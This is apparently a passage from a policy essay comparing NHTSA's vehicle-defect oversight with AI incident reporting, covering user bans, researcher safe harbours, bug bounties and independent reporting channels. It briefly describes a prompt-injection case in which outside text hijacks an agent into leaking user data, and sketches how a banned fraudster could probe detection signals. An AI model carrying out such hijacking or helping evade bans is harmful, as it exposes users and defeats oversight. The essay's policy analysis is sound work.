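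NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records but had never done so, and the head of its defects office called the arrangement an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. In late 2011 or early 2012, agency staff asked the company about inconsistencies, but NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. An AI provider under a similar duty could also leave things out, so regulators would need to check its records from time to time.

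A separate NHTSA order covers crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Companies named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash led to, for example, a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes an amendment that eased some of these duties from 16 June 2025. Companies now generally have five days to report a serious crash, whereas they previously had to report some crashes within one day. In May 2026 the agency sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

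The company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash before reporting it. This makes the order much easier to apply than California's SB 53, which requires judging whether an AI incident involved, for example, a loss of control.

Clear triggers don't guarantee that companies report on time. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

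### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while they were moving, sometimes just because the driver's knee had brushed the key ring. When the switch slipped, the engine shut off and the power steering, power brakes and air bags were disabled. GM eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States over the defect. By 12 June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries, and the final death count was 124.

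NHTSA had received evidence of the defect since 2003, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General later established:

| Date | What NHTSA had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion driver's complaint that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys | Contractors filed it under "unknown or other" and headlight switches |
| June 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt owner's letter identifying the ignition switch as the cause | It led to no investigation of the switch |
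| April–June 2007 | A crash study and a police report on the same fatal accident, both linking the switch to air bags that didn't open | Defects staff didn't review the study, and two who read the police report missed the link |
| November 2007 | A proposal to investigate the air bags, citing four deaths | A panel rejected it without recording why |
| 2010 | New complaints about the air bags | A screener dropped the matter because the rate of complaints was falling |
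| 2012–2013 | 13 GM field reports that may have concerned the switch | Staff reviewed one before the recall, mostly because their software couldn't read GM's new file format |

The Cobalt owner wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one," and explained how a service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee. Her report still didn't lead NHTSA to the ignition switch, and few chatbot users could send one as good.

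Part of the problem was a lack of staff. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 each working day, and one employee screened them all first, spending roughly half of his time on it. If that was four hours a day, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight colleagues for a closer look. In the year or so before the GM recall, only 27 of the 926 complaints about the recalled cars, or 3%, were forwarded. Eleven of those 27 alleged that front air bags hadn't opened, but the screeners saw no trend worth pursuing or judged the hazard minimal.

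More staff might not have been enough, because the agency also misunderstood the technology. The panel that rejected the 2007 proposal believed the air bags hadn't deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. Officials told the auditors that they hadn't understood how dangerous the switch was before the recall. Three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them.

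NHTSA took false reassurance from the statistics. At the 2007 meeting, an investigator argued against opening a case because air bag complaints were about as common for these cars as for similar models. The auditors found more generally that when NHTSA analyzed manufacturers' data, it hadn't consistently worked out what its test results would look like without a defect, so it couldn't tell a real signal from chance. Staff who interpreted the results said they had no training in statistics.

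A Wisconsin state trooper investigating the fatal Cobalt crash got much closer to the answer. The trooper searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about ignition switches turning off in the same model, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and kept the air bags from opening. The trooper had connected the complaints to a death seven years before the recall. That would have been much harder for someone outside the agency if the complaints had been private, as those sent to AI providers are.

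The auditors didn't examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew. Later in 2015, GM admitted in a $900 million settlement with federal prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect to the agency. That makes NHTSA's mistakes easier to understand, though it had enough evidence to investigate without GM's help. Consumerist's *Another Report Finds NHTSA Failed To Hold Automakers Responsible For Defects* (2015) notes that internal reports had also criticised the agency's handling of the case less than a month before the audit.

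The Inspector General made 17 recommendations, and NHTSA has since reorganised its defects office. The office grew from about 40 staff in 2015 to more than 90 by 2020. Investigators responsible for each manufacturer now read the complaints about its vehicles every day. In 2019 about 43% of complaints received further substantive review. The lone screener used to forward 10%, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

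The drivers who complained about the switch had little to fear from GM, which couldn't take their cars away, but this didn't make their complaints effective. A rule against punishing people who report AI failures would also be ineffective if nobody with the right training read the reports.

### Tesla's repair agreements in 2016

Manufacturers have sometimes used contracts that could discourage complaints. In 2016 Tesla offered to pay part of the cost of repairing a Model S suspension that was out of warranty. In return, it asked the owner to sign a "Goodwill Agreement" that required him to keep the payment and the incident behind it confidential and to give up related legal claims.

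When the agreement became public that June, NHTSA called it "troublesome". The agency had already told Tesla that any language implying that customers shouldn't contact NHTSA about safety was unacceptable, and that it expected the company to remove such language.

Tesla replied in a blog post that it would never ask a customer not to talk to NHTSA. It argued that the agreement didn't mention the government and existed to stop people from accepting a free or discounted repair and then using it against Tesla in court. Tesla also pointed out that the owner had complained to NHTSA. It promised to work with the agency to see whether it could handle such cases differently.

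Tesla's explanation is plausible, since companies often ask for a release when they pay for something they don't think they owe. But an owner who has promised to keep an incident confidential could easily conclude that the promise forbids describing it on a government form. NHTSA objected to what the wording implied, whatever Tesla had meant. By that standard, Anthropic's clause on "reputational harms" and Mistral's ban on reporting incidents to authorities would both need clearer exceptions for safety reports.

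### Tesla's terms for software testers in 2021

Five years later, NHTSA raised the same objection to Tesla's terms for people testing Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this was a Level 2 system that needed constant supervision. Tesla let a limited number of employees and customers try an unfinished version on public roads if they accepted a non-disclosure agreement.

Techdirt's *Tesla 'Self-Driving' NDA Hopes To Hide The Reality Of An Unfinished Product* (2021) quotes an investigation by the news site Motherboard, which had confirmed with several testers the wording of Tesla's nondisclosure agreement. The agreement prohibited testers from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides, and urged them not to post material that could make Tesla look bad.

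On 12 October 2021 NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter that it relied on consumers' reports to find defects, and that any agreement that might "prevent or dissuade" testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was unacceptable. It added that even limits on what testers could share publicly harmed its ability to get safety information. By this reasoning, a tester who told NHTSA everything but posted nothing online would still deprive it of information, perhaps because other drivers with the same problem wouldn't recognise it from the tester's video and report it.

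The letter came with an order giving Tesla until 1 November to hand over the agreements, explain how testers accepted them, and state whether it had similar terms for ordinary users of Autopilot, its standard driver-assistance system. A company officer had to answer under oath. Tesla risked penalties of up to $22,992 a day, capped at about $115 million, if it didn't respond fully.

Tesla seems to have dropped the terms just before the letter. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said he wasn't sure why the agreement existed. On 11 October he appeared to confirm on Twitter that the newest version of the software came without it. Many testers had ignored the agreement, and Tesla had left videos of the software performing badly up on YouTube. The press coverage therefore probably did more to end the restriction than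 NHTSA's order did, though the order made it riskier for Tesla to bring one back.

Tesla's sworn explanation doesn't appear to be public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) says Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire response in the same investigation, so there is no public version of that response. A February 2022 notice concerns another such request. Neither notice identifies the questions Tesla was answering, so it isn't certain that they include the ones about the agreements.

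NHTSA could intervene because Congress had made it responsible for vehicle defects and given it the power to demand documents. No US agency has the same responsibility for chatbots. The FTC can demand information from AI companies, but its job is to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice without its provider deceiving anyone.

### Switching off features remotely

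Federal law forbids carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing an employee for giving NHTSA information about a defect. It doesn't protect car owners in the same way. For most of the industry's history, owners hardly needed such protection because the company had no practical way to punish someone who already had the car, but remote software updates now provide one.

Tesla controlled who could test Full Self-Driving. According to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, customers had to keep a high "safety score" for a week. The score partly depended on how often the car had shut off its self-driving features because the driver seemed inattentive. NHTSA owned a Tesla with the Full Self-Driving option, but in January 2022 it had to ask the company for the test software. Its attempts to earn a high enough score had failed, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta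 After Old Request Surfaces*.

Tesla also suspends driver assistance, typically for about a week, when a driver repeatedly ignores warnings to pay attention. It extended these suspensions in a December 2023 recall of every Tesla with Autopilot, after an NHTSA investigation found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

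These suspensions resemble AI bans. Software can misclassify the user's behaviour, for instance by recording a driver who is looking at the dashboard as looking at a phone. The user loses something they may have paid for. There is also a good reason for the penalty, because an inattentive driver can kill other people, as can someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. A rule that let drivers keep Autopilot by filing a complaint would be dangerous.

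But a suspended driver is much better off than Nora would be after a ban. The driver gets warnings first, is suspended only for a set time, and can still drive the car to work. If Autopilot had swerved towards a barrier the day before, the driver could report it to NHTSA and let an inspector examine the car. The driver would mainly lose the chance to test whether Autopilot would swerve again.

The closest vehicle equivalent to a ban for reporting is a case involving a Tesla employee. CNBC reported in March 2022 that Tesla had fired him and that he had published videos of Full Self-Driving on YouTube, including one in which his car hit a post. He said the company had also cut off the software in the car he owned, although he had no record of misusing it. His case differs from an ordinary customer's because Tesla could argue that his videos conflicted with his work.

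### What investigators can check afterwards

Investigators can examine a crashed car as physical evidence. After a Tesla hit a turning lorry in Virginia in July 2023, investigators inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. For its Autopilot investigation, described in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA analysed 446 crashes in detail using sources such as onboard video, data logs and event data recorders, which store technical information from the seconds around a crash.

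In 143 of those crashes, the front of the car hit something in its path. The agency had enough data in 109 of them to measure how long the hazard would have been visible, and in 59 the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. That finding strongly suggested that drivers weren't watching the road, and the agency could hardly have established it from complaints alone.

Even so, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions for another 510 crashes, with video and logs for only some of them. Where the video and logs were missing, it recorded how confident it was in its assessment. Someone investigating chatbot failures without access to the provider's logs would have to treat most cases that way.

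A car's software can also change before anyone examines it. In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent out an update meant to help its cars detect emergency vehicle lights. In a letter about the update, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that manufacturers must start a recall when they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. So a company can't avoid the recall rules by quietly fixing a defect remotely. OpenAI had no such legal duty when it withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update, but it chose to publish an explanation.

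An outsider has even less to inspect when the model is hosted. Nora has no copy of the model that answered her, and the provider may have replaced it by the time she leaves hospital. In one respect her case should be easier to investigate than a crash, because nobody can repeat a crash exactly. If the provider has kept the old model, its settings and the conversation, it can ask the model her question hundreds of times and count the bad answers.

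A company's own records can also miss the harm. NHTSA found that Tesla didn't know about every crash involving Autopilot, because a car can send data only if it has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Tesla also mostly received data on crashes that set off air bags or similar devices, and air bags open in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA found some of the crashes Tesla had missed through its own sources. A chatbot provider's record is fuller, but it ends with the conversation. Nora went to hospital ten days after her conversation, and her provider won't know unless somebody tells it.

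## Protecting the reporter's account without protecting misuse

Any protection for people like Nora has to leave providers able to stop fraudsters quickly. A rule that nobody who has reported an AI failure may lose their account would protect her, but it would also protect any fraudster who had filed a report.

### Why providers want to ban quickly

Some people use AI services to do terrible things. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports, or about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page. The page doesn't say how many people were behind those reports, and one person may account for many of them. But few people would want OpenAI to wait for an appeal to be decided before cutting off the users responsible.

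Criminals can also use AI to break into computers. If an attacker depends on a commercial model, perhaps through an illicit reseller, the provider can cut off the attack by closing the account behind it. A ban can't stop someone who runs an open model on their own machine.

With fraud, the cost of waiting is easier to estimate. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to send 500 personalised messages an hour, one recipient in 1,000 loses $1,000, and a wrongful ban costs an innocent user $500. If the provider gives the fraudster 24 hours to explain himself, he sends another 12,000 messages and takes $12,000 from 12 people. The provider therefore reduces total harm by immediately banning any account with more than a 4% chance of belonging to such a fraudster. Among accounts right at that threshold, 24 in 25 belong to innocent users.

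This uncomfortable result depends on the ban working. If the fraudster returns an hour later with a new account, the ban prevents only $500 of harm, and the provider should be at least 50% sure before imposing it. Providers therefore have a strong interest in making bans hard to evade.

### Why providers keep their reasons short

A detailed explanation of a ban can help a fraudster return. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a programme that pays outsiders for finding safety problems, including ways to evade bans or manipulate "account trust signals" (OpenAI, 2026). Since it pays to learn about these weaknesses, OpenAI is unlikely to describe its signals to the people it bans.

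Suppose that one of eight signals, such as a payment card or a device, led to the fraudster's ban. If the notice names the signal, he changes it and returns. If the notice gives no reason, he can open another account with four of the eight changed, see whether it survives, and keep halving the possibilities, which takes three test accounts. Real systems combine signals and can delay a ban to confuse him, so he would probably need more. But he can lose accounts and keep trying, while Nora has one account and perhaps one appeal. Withholding the reason slows him down, but it also means she doesn't know what to rebut in her appeal.

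A provider could reduce this problem by telling the user which message led to the ban and which rule it applied, without explaining how its software flagged the message. If Nora learned that the provider had read a particular message as promoting self-harm, she could explain what she meant. Someone who was actually promoting self-harm might learn to reword the message, but that seems a minor drawback. The case for secrecy is stronger when the provider bans someone over a linked account or a payment card, because giving the reason would also reveal how the provider identified them.

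### What the 2024 proposal would require

The best-known plan for protecting testers is the pair of safe harbours that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone whose good-faith research follows its rules for disclosing flaws. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The company can't promise immunity from prosecution, and generating certain images is a crime in some places, even as a test.

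Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It must not restrict research for going against the company's interests, and it must restore accounts it penalised by mistake. The protection covers research into anything the usage policy prohibits, so it would include a study of whether a chatbot tells patients to stop taking their medicine.

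Researchers must test within scope and report promptly, without violating anyone's privacy, destroying data or disrupting the service. If a flaw exposes another person's data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues consider it most important that the company alone doesn't decide who acted in good faith. Under their plan, that judgement comes afterwards and depends on what the researcher did. A researcher who broke the rules would lose the protection, and one sued by the company would have to justify their conduct in court.

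The proposal includes two ways to protect accounts. In one, universities, government bodies or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation gets its own access keys, authorises its researchers and is responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A company could undermine this by choosing only a few friendly partners, so the proposal suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme for sharing AI resources, help choose them.

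Companies unwilling to share that control could instead publish their criteria for access, explain their decisions on applications by a set deadline, and let researchers appeal suspensions, ideally to independent reviewers.

### Whether the proposal would help malicious users

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue that their safe harbours wouldn't hinder enforcement, because only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules would qualify. This is convincing for lawsuits. A court case takes months, so by the time a judge has to decide, the researcher has either reported the flaw or not. Criminals with disposable accounts also probably don't worry much about a lawsuit over the terms of service.

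Bans are different because the provider often has to act before anyone can judge good faith. It may have only minutes to decide what to do about a stranger asking for password-stealing software, and the report that would show the stranger was a researcher might arrive a week later. In a post for the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, several of the proposal's authors acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious actors. They accept that someone may have to review an exemption in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension.

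Vetting researchers in advance mostly keeps criminals from using the safe harbour. A criminal would have to fool a university or steal its key, and the provider could switch that key off. But if the provider lets unknown accounts keep working while it investigates, criminals get the same extra time as researchers, and the claim that the safe harbour doesn't protect misuse fails. If the provider bans unknown accounts first and restores the researchers' accounts later, criminals gain no time, but the safe harbour gives an unvetted researcher little more than a good appeals process.

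Even that process can let some malicious users back in. Suppose a provider bans 100 researchers and 10,000 malicious users. All the researchers appeal, and reviewers restore 90 of their accounts. If 500 malicious users also claim to be researchers and reviewers wrongly believe one in ten, 50 of them return. If 2,000 make the claim, 200 return at the same error rate, more than twice the number of researchers restored.

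The claim that the plan would help no malicious users is a little too strong, though many of them could have opened new accounts anyway. Reviewers could catch more false claims by asking for evidence from before the ban, such as a registered research plan, and the proposal sketches a register for this. But Nora couldn't have registered anything, because she didn't know the chatbot would give her bad advice.

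### What companies promise in 2026

A year after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Companies have since added programmes, but most of their promises still apply to security researchers and cover lawsuits, not account bans.

In its current bug bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research but doesn't mention account bans. It generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its rules, but it reserves "final and sole discretion", the arrangement that the 2024 proposal was meant to end. The programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge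 security reports within three business days but sets no deadline for answering those emails. In July 2026 it also described an anti-retaliation policy that protects employees who raise safety concerns.

OpenAI's new programme is broader because a problem doesn't have to be a security flaw. Researchers apply to take part. Many eligible problems involve AI agents. For example, a stranger's text might hijack an agent and make it leak the user's information, though the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of harm. OpenAI may also reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there is a specific way to fix them. Nora's case meets the first condition, but she could hardly tell OpenAI how to fix its model. OpenAI's announcement contains no promise about participants' accounts.

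Outside pressure has led to some change. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope unclear.

Google also excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems from its AI reward programme and asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with content. That is reasonable, since an engineer can usually confirm a security hole once and close it, while a bad answer may appear one time in 50. OpenAI's older security programme has rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so companies can work with outsiders on security holes. But people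 who report harmful answers to Google have only a feedback tool, without the rules that a reward programme sets for the company and the reporter.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for Anthropic and other businesses, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests for unintended outputs and for ways around safety measures. HackerOne advises that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to accepted practice in the field.

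Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for security research is on by default for new programmes. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that participating companies promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties pursue them. HackerOne's description of the scheme doesn't mention account bans.

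The software-hosting site GitHub promises not to sue or call the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bug bounty policy, and it gives researchers a limited exemption from its site rules. Few of the AI schemes make allowance for accidents.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, contains the clearest promise about accounts. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes banning an evaluator's account.

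The promise covers evaluators whom the provider has selected to study "systemic risks". They must not deliberately disrupt the model, mishandle confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The same part of the code lists user feedback and anonymous reporting channels as ways to monitor a model, but it doesn't protect the people who use them.

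| Scheme | Who qualifies | Promise about lawsuits | Promise about bans | Who decides good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Good-faith researchers | Yes | Reasonable efforts to avoid them | Not the company alone |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Security researchers | Yes | None | Anthropic |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith researchers, if the company opts in | Yes | None | Both sides, guided by accepted practice |
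| EU code | Selected independent evaluators | Yes | Yes, if they meet five conditions | Not specified |

### People who weren't looking for a failure

Nora would fit badly into any of these schemes. Anthropic's bug bounty covers people who test its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability, but she was asking about her medicine. It also forbids researchers to tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Security researchers can accept that rule, but it would be unreasonable to impose it on a patient like Nora, who would have told the hospital staff what had happened long before she thought of telling the provider.

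The main benefit, protection from lawsuits, would also be of little use to her, since she isn't likely to fear being sued over one question to a chatbot. But if she lost the account, she would lose the evidence with it.

Extending the schemes to more researchers wouldn't change this. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute describes a 2025 paper by 34 authors that calls for requiring providers to offer safe harbours. That would help testers, since companies could no longer opt out. But testers earn their protection by planning and documenting their work, and an ordinary user has done neither when the failure happens. Rules for ordinary users have to depend on what happened in the conversation and what the provider does next.

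This section compares four such rules using Nora and another invented user, Victor. Victor gets a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a bank, along with a program that steals passwords. Each time it complies, he presses the report button and writes that it has produced something dangerous. If the provider objects, he will claim that he was testing the chatbot.

| Rule | Effect for Nora | Effect for Victor |
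|---|---|---|
| A report can't be grounds for a ban | Protects her from retaliation, but not from a misreading of her messages | The provider can still ban him for the fraud |
| A person reads a reported conversation before any penalty | A reviewer can see that she was asking for help | He gains time, unless the provider can restrict him meanwhile |
| The provider may cut off functions but must keep records and appeals open | She keeps her evidence | He loses his tools at once |
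| An outsider reviews disputed bans | She gets a second opinion that the provider doesn't control | He probably loses, after taking up a reviewer's time |

### A report can't be grounds for a ban

A version of this rule already protects providers. The EU code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, treats a provider's report of a serious incident as "not an admission of wrongdoing". It would be fair to give users the same assurance when they report an incident to the provider.

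It is difficult to decide how much of a reported conversation the provider may use against the user. If it may use none, Victor can keep each night's work from counting against him by reporting it, but if it may use everything, Nora still risks being banned for a message in the conversation she reports.

A compromise would forbid the provider to penalise minor violations that it learned about only from the report. The provider could still act on anything its systems had flagged independently, and on serious dangers however it learned of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which companies can receive lighter penalties if they find their own violations through audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Reporting would add almost nothing to Nora's risk of a ban. Victor would gain very little, because a password-stealing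 program is a serious danger whoever reports it.

To enforce the rule, someone would have to check why the provider looked at the conversation. A provider that wanted to punish a complaint could run its classifier over the user's old messages until it found a violation. Providers should therefore record when they received each report, when each flag was raised, and what prompted each check. A provider would then have to explain any ban that followed a complaint with no earlier flag.

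### A person reads the conversation before any penalty

This rule would help Nora most if the provider were about to ban her for her messages about self-harm. A reviewer who read the whole exchange would see a frightened woman asking about her medicine and a chatbot giving her dangerous advice.

Providers couldn't easily read a conversation behind every ban. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. At five minutes each, the reading would have taken about 950,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 1,100 people for six months. If providers had to read only reported conversations, and 1% of the banned users had reported one, 11 people could do it.

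If a report postponed a ban, Victor would report everything, and he could write a script to do it. If a fifth of the banned users did the same, the provider would need about 220 reviewers, and Nora's report would wait behind Victor's. The rule is therefore practical only if the provider can restrict an account while the report awaits review.

Reviewers also need better evidence than the user's stated motive. Anthropic asks security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, and a reviewer could apply a looser form of that test. Nora asked one question, while Victor asked for 40 versions of the same email and then for the names of more banks. It also matters whether Victor reported the first harmful answer at once or only after a warning.

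These signs can mislead reviewers, because a person in distress may ask the same question many times and a careful criminal may stop early. Reviewers should therefore use the test to inform their judgement, not as another automatic filter.

### Cutting off functions while keeping records

A provider can stop someone from misusing an account without closing it. It could block all new replies, or only certain kinds, while still letting the user log in, export old conversations and appeal. Anthropic already restricts risky cybersecurity work on some models and lets professionals apply for access through a verification programme. A provider could similarly withdraw particular functions from a user it suspects of misuse.

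This would help providers as well as users. In the fraud example, the provider was right to ban anyone with more than a 4% chance of being the fraudster, because a wrongful ban cost $500. If an innocent user lost only a few days of new replies, worth perhaps $20, the threshold would drop below 0.2%. The provider could then stop Victor on much weaker evidence, but it would also inconvenience many more innocent people. The restriction should therefore expire within days unless a person confirms it, because without a time limit it would amount to a ban.

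The provider would have to withhold some records. It can't return child sexual abuse material to anyone, and it shouldn't give Victor another copy of his program, though he has probably saved one. It could remove those items and leave the rest, with a note showing where something is missing. If it suspects that someone has broken into an account, it should confirm the user's identity before releasing any records, or the intruder could download Nora's medical history.

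This rule covers more kinds of ban than the other three. Nora would keep her evidence whether the provider banned her for complaining, because it misread her messages, or because she failed an identity check. A promise not to retaliate would help only if she were banned for complaining.

### An outsider reviews disputed bans

The other rules let the provider review its own decisions. Nora may reasonably doubt that the company whose chatbot gave the advice will judge her case fairly, and an independent reviewer could decide it instead.

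The number of cases might be manageable. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 imply roughly 356,000 unsuccessful appeals. If 5% of those users went to an outside reviewer and each case took half an hour, about ten people could handle them. Victor might appeal too, since he would lose nothing by trying, but a reviewer who saw his 40 emails to bank customers could decide his case in less than half an hour.

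An outside reviewer could also ease the conflict over giving reasons for a ban. The provider could show the reviewer in confidence which signals led to the ban, and the reviewer could tell the user whether the evidence supported it. Victor would learn that he had lost but not how the provider had caught him. Nora would have to take some of the reviewer's reasoning on trust, but that is still better than getting no explanation from the company she is complaining about.

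The scheme would need a rule for providers that don't cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe, which received the disputed content in very few of its suspension cases, may rule in the user's favor by default. That is tolerable for a social media profile, but it would be reckless to give Victor back his tools because a provider missed a deadline. A safer default would release the user's records and leave the disputed functions off until someone had read the conversation. Providers could then keep those functions off by not answering, so the reviewer should publish how often each provider fails to answer, and a regulator should be able to fine those that do.

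## Building an independent channel for AI adverse events

Even if a provider promised never to punish users for reporting, Nora would still be sending her report to the company whose chatbot told her to stop her medicine. That company would decide whether to investigate, what to tell her and whether to tell anyone else. An independent channel would give those decisions to someone else. Most of the parts of such a channel already exist in medicine, aviation, consumer finance or AI research, but nobody seems to have combined them for chatbot users.

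### The 2025 proposal and its working version

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends three changes. People who find flaws would use a standard report and follow shared rules of engagement. Providers would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than security, with safe harbours for researchers. The industry would build shared infrastructure to send each report to every company it concerns.

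The shared infrastructure matters because different companies' models often have the same flaw. If one chatbot too readily attributes a patient's distress to a medicine, its competitors may too. But a report to one company usually stays with that company. Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would forward reports to developers, data suppliers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would delay publication for a set period and consider requests to extend it.

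In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw now tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to send it, email one company, or post it on social media. The talk included ordinary users among the people who could report flaws, but the plan suits testers better. Its standard report calls for the steps to reproduce a flaw and how often it occurs, and Nora can't safely repeat her question to find out. Whoever runs a channel for users would have to do that testing for them.

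FLARE-AI is a working version of the reporting form. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Their form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a report that software can read, and the user can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

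FLARE-AI solves the problem of where to send a report, but it doesn't oblige any recipient to answer, and it isn't designed for filing reports with regulators. Its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Other designs

*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a voluntary national hub where people harmed by AI, developers, researchers and whistleblowers could report to the US government. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours a government system. It suggests passing reports to agencies with the relevant expertise, and warns that several overlapping systems could tire people out.

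In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose starting by requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while letting users report less serious ones. They would extend existing systems where possible, so that reports of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. This would save money, but Nora's case might not be any agency's responsibility, because her chatbot probably isn't a medical device.

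Dai and colleagues focus on what happens after reports arrive. They propose collecting people's experiences with one named system, looking for patterns as reports accumulate, and deciding beforehand what sort of pattern should trigger action.

| Design | Who receives reports | What counts | Who must respond | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre, Klyman and colleagues | A coordination centre, which forwards them | Any flaw in general-purpose AI | Nobody by law | The flaw, after a delay |
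| FLARE-AI | Recipients the reporter chooses | Any flaw or incident | Nobody | Depends on the recipients |
| Dai and colleagues | The provider, a business customer or an outside body | Bad experiences with one system | Whoever runs the channel, once a pattern appears | Depends on who runs it |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* | Government | Harms defined broadly enough to include surprises | Agencies, using their existing powers | Summaries or anonymised findings |

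None of these designs requires a provider to answer an individual user. In consumer finance, Dai and colleagues describe how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes customers' complaints to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. They know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns. A good channel would need both a duty on providers to reply and a team that looks for patterns.

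### Taking Nora's report

Suppose the provider has banned Nora and she has little more than her screenshot. The channel's form must therefore work without an account at any AI company. FLARE-AI's opening questions would suit her fairly well. They cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes, no and no, she can skip the questions about attackers. After people who tried early versions complained that some questions lacked an "unknown" option, the designers added one. Nora would need it for the question about the model version.

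The channel's most urgent job is to stop the provider from deleting the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentions that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to study attempts to get round the safeguards. If Nora's provider kept conversations for only 30 days and she spent three weeks in hospital, it would delete the advice the day before she came home. On the day she is admitted, her brother should be able to request a hold on her conversations with a form of two or three questions, and file the full report later.

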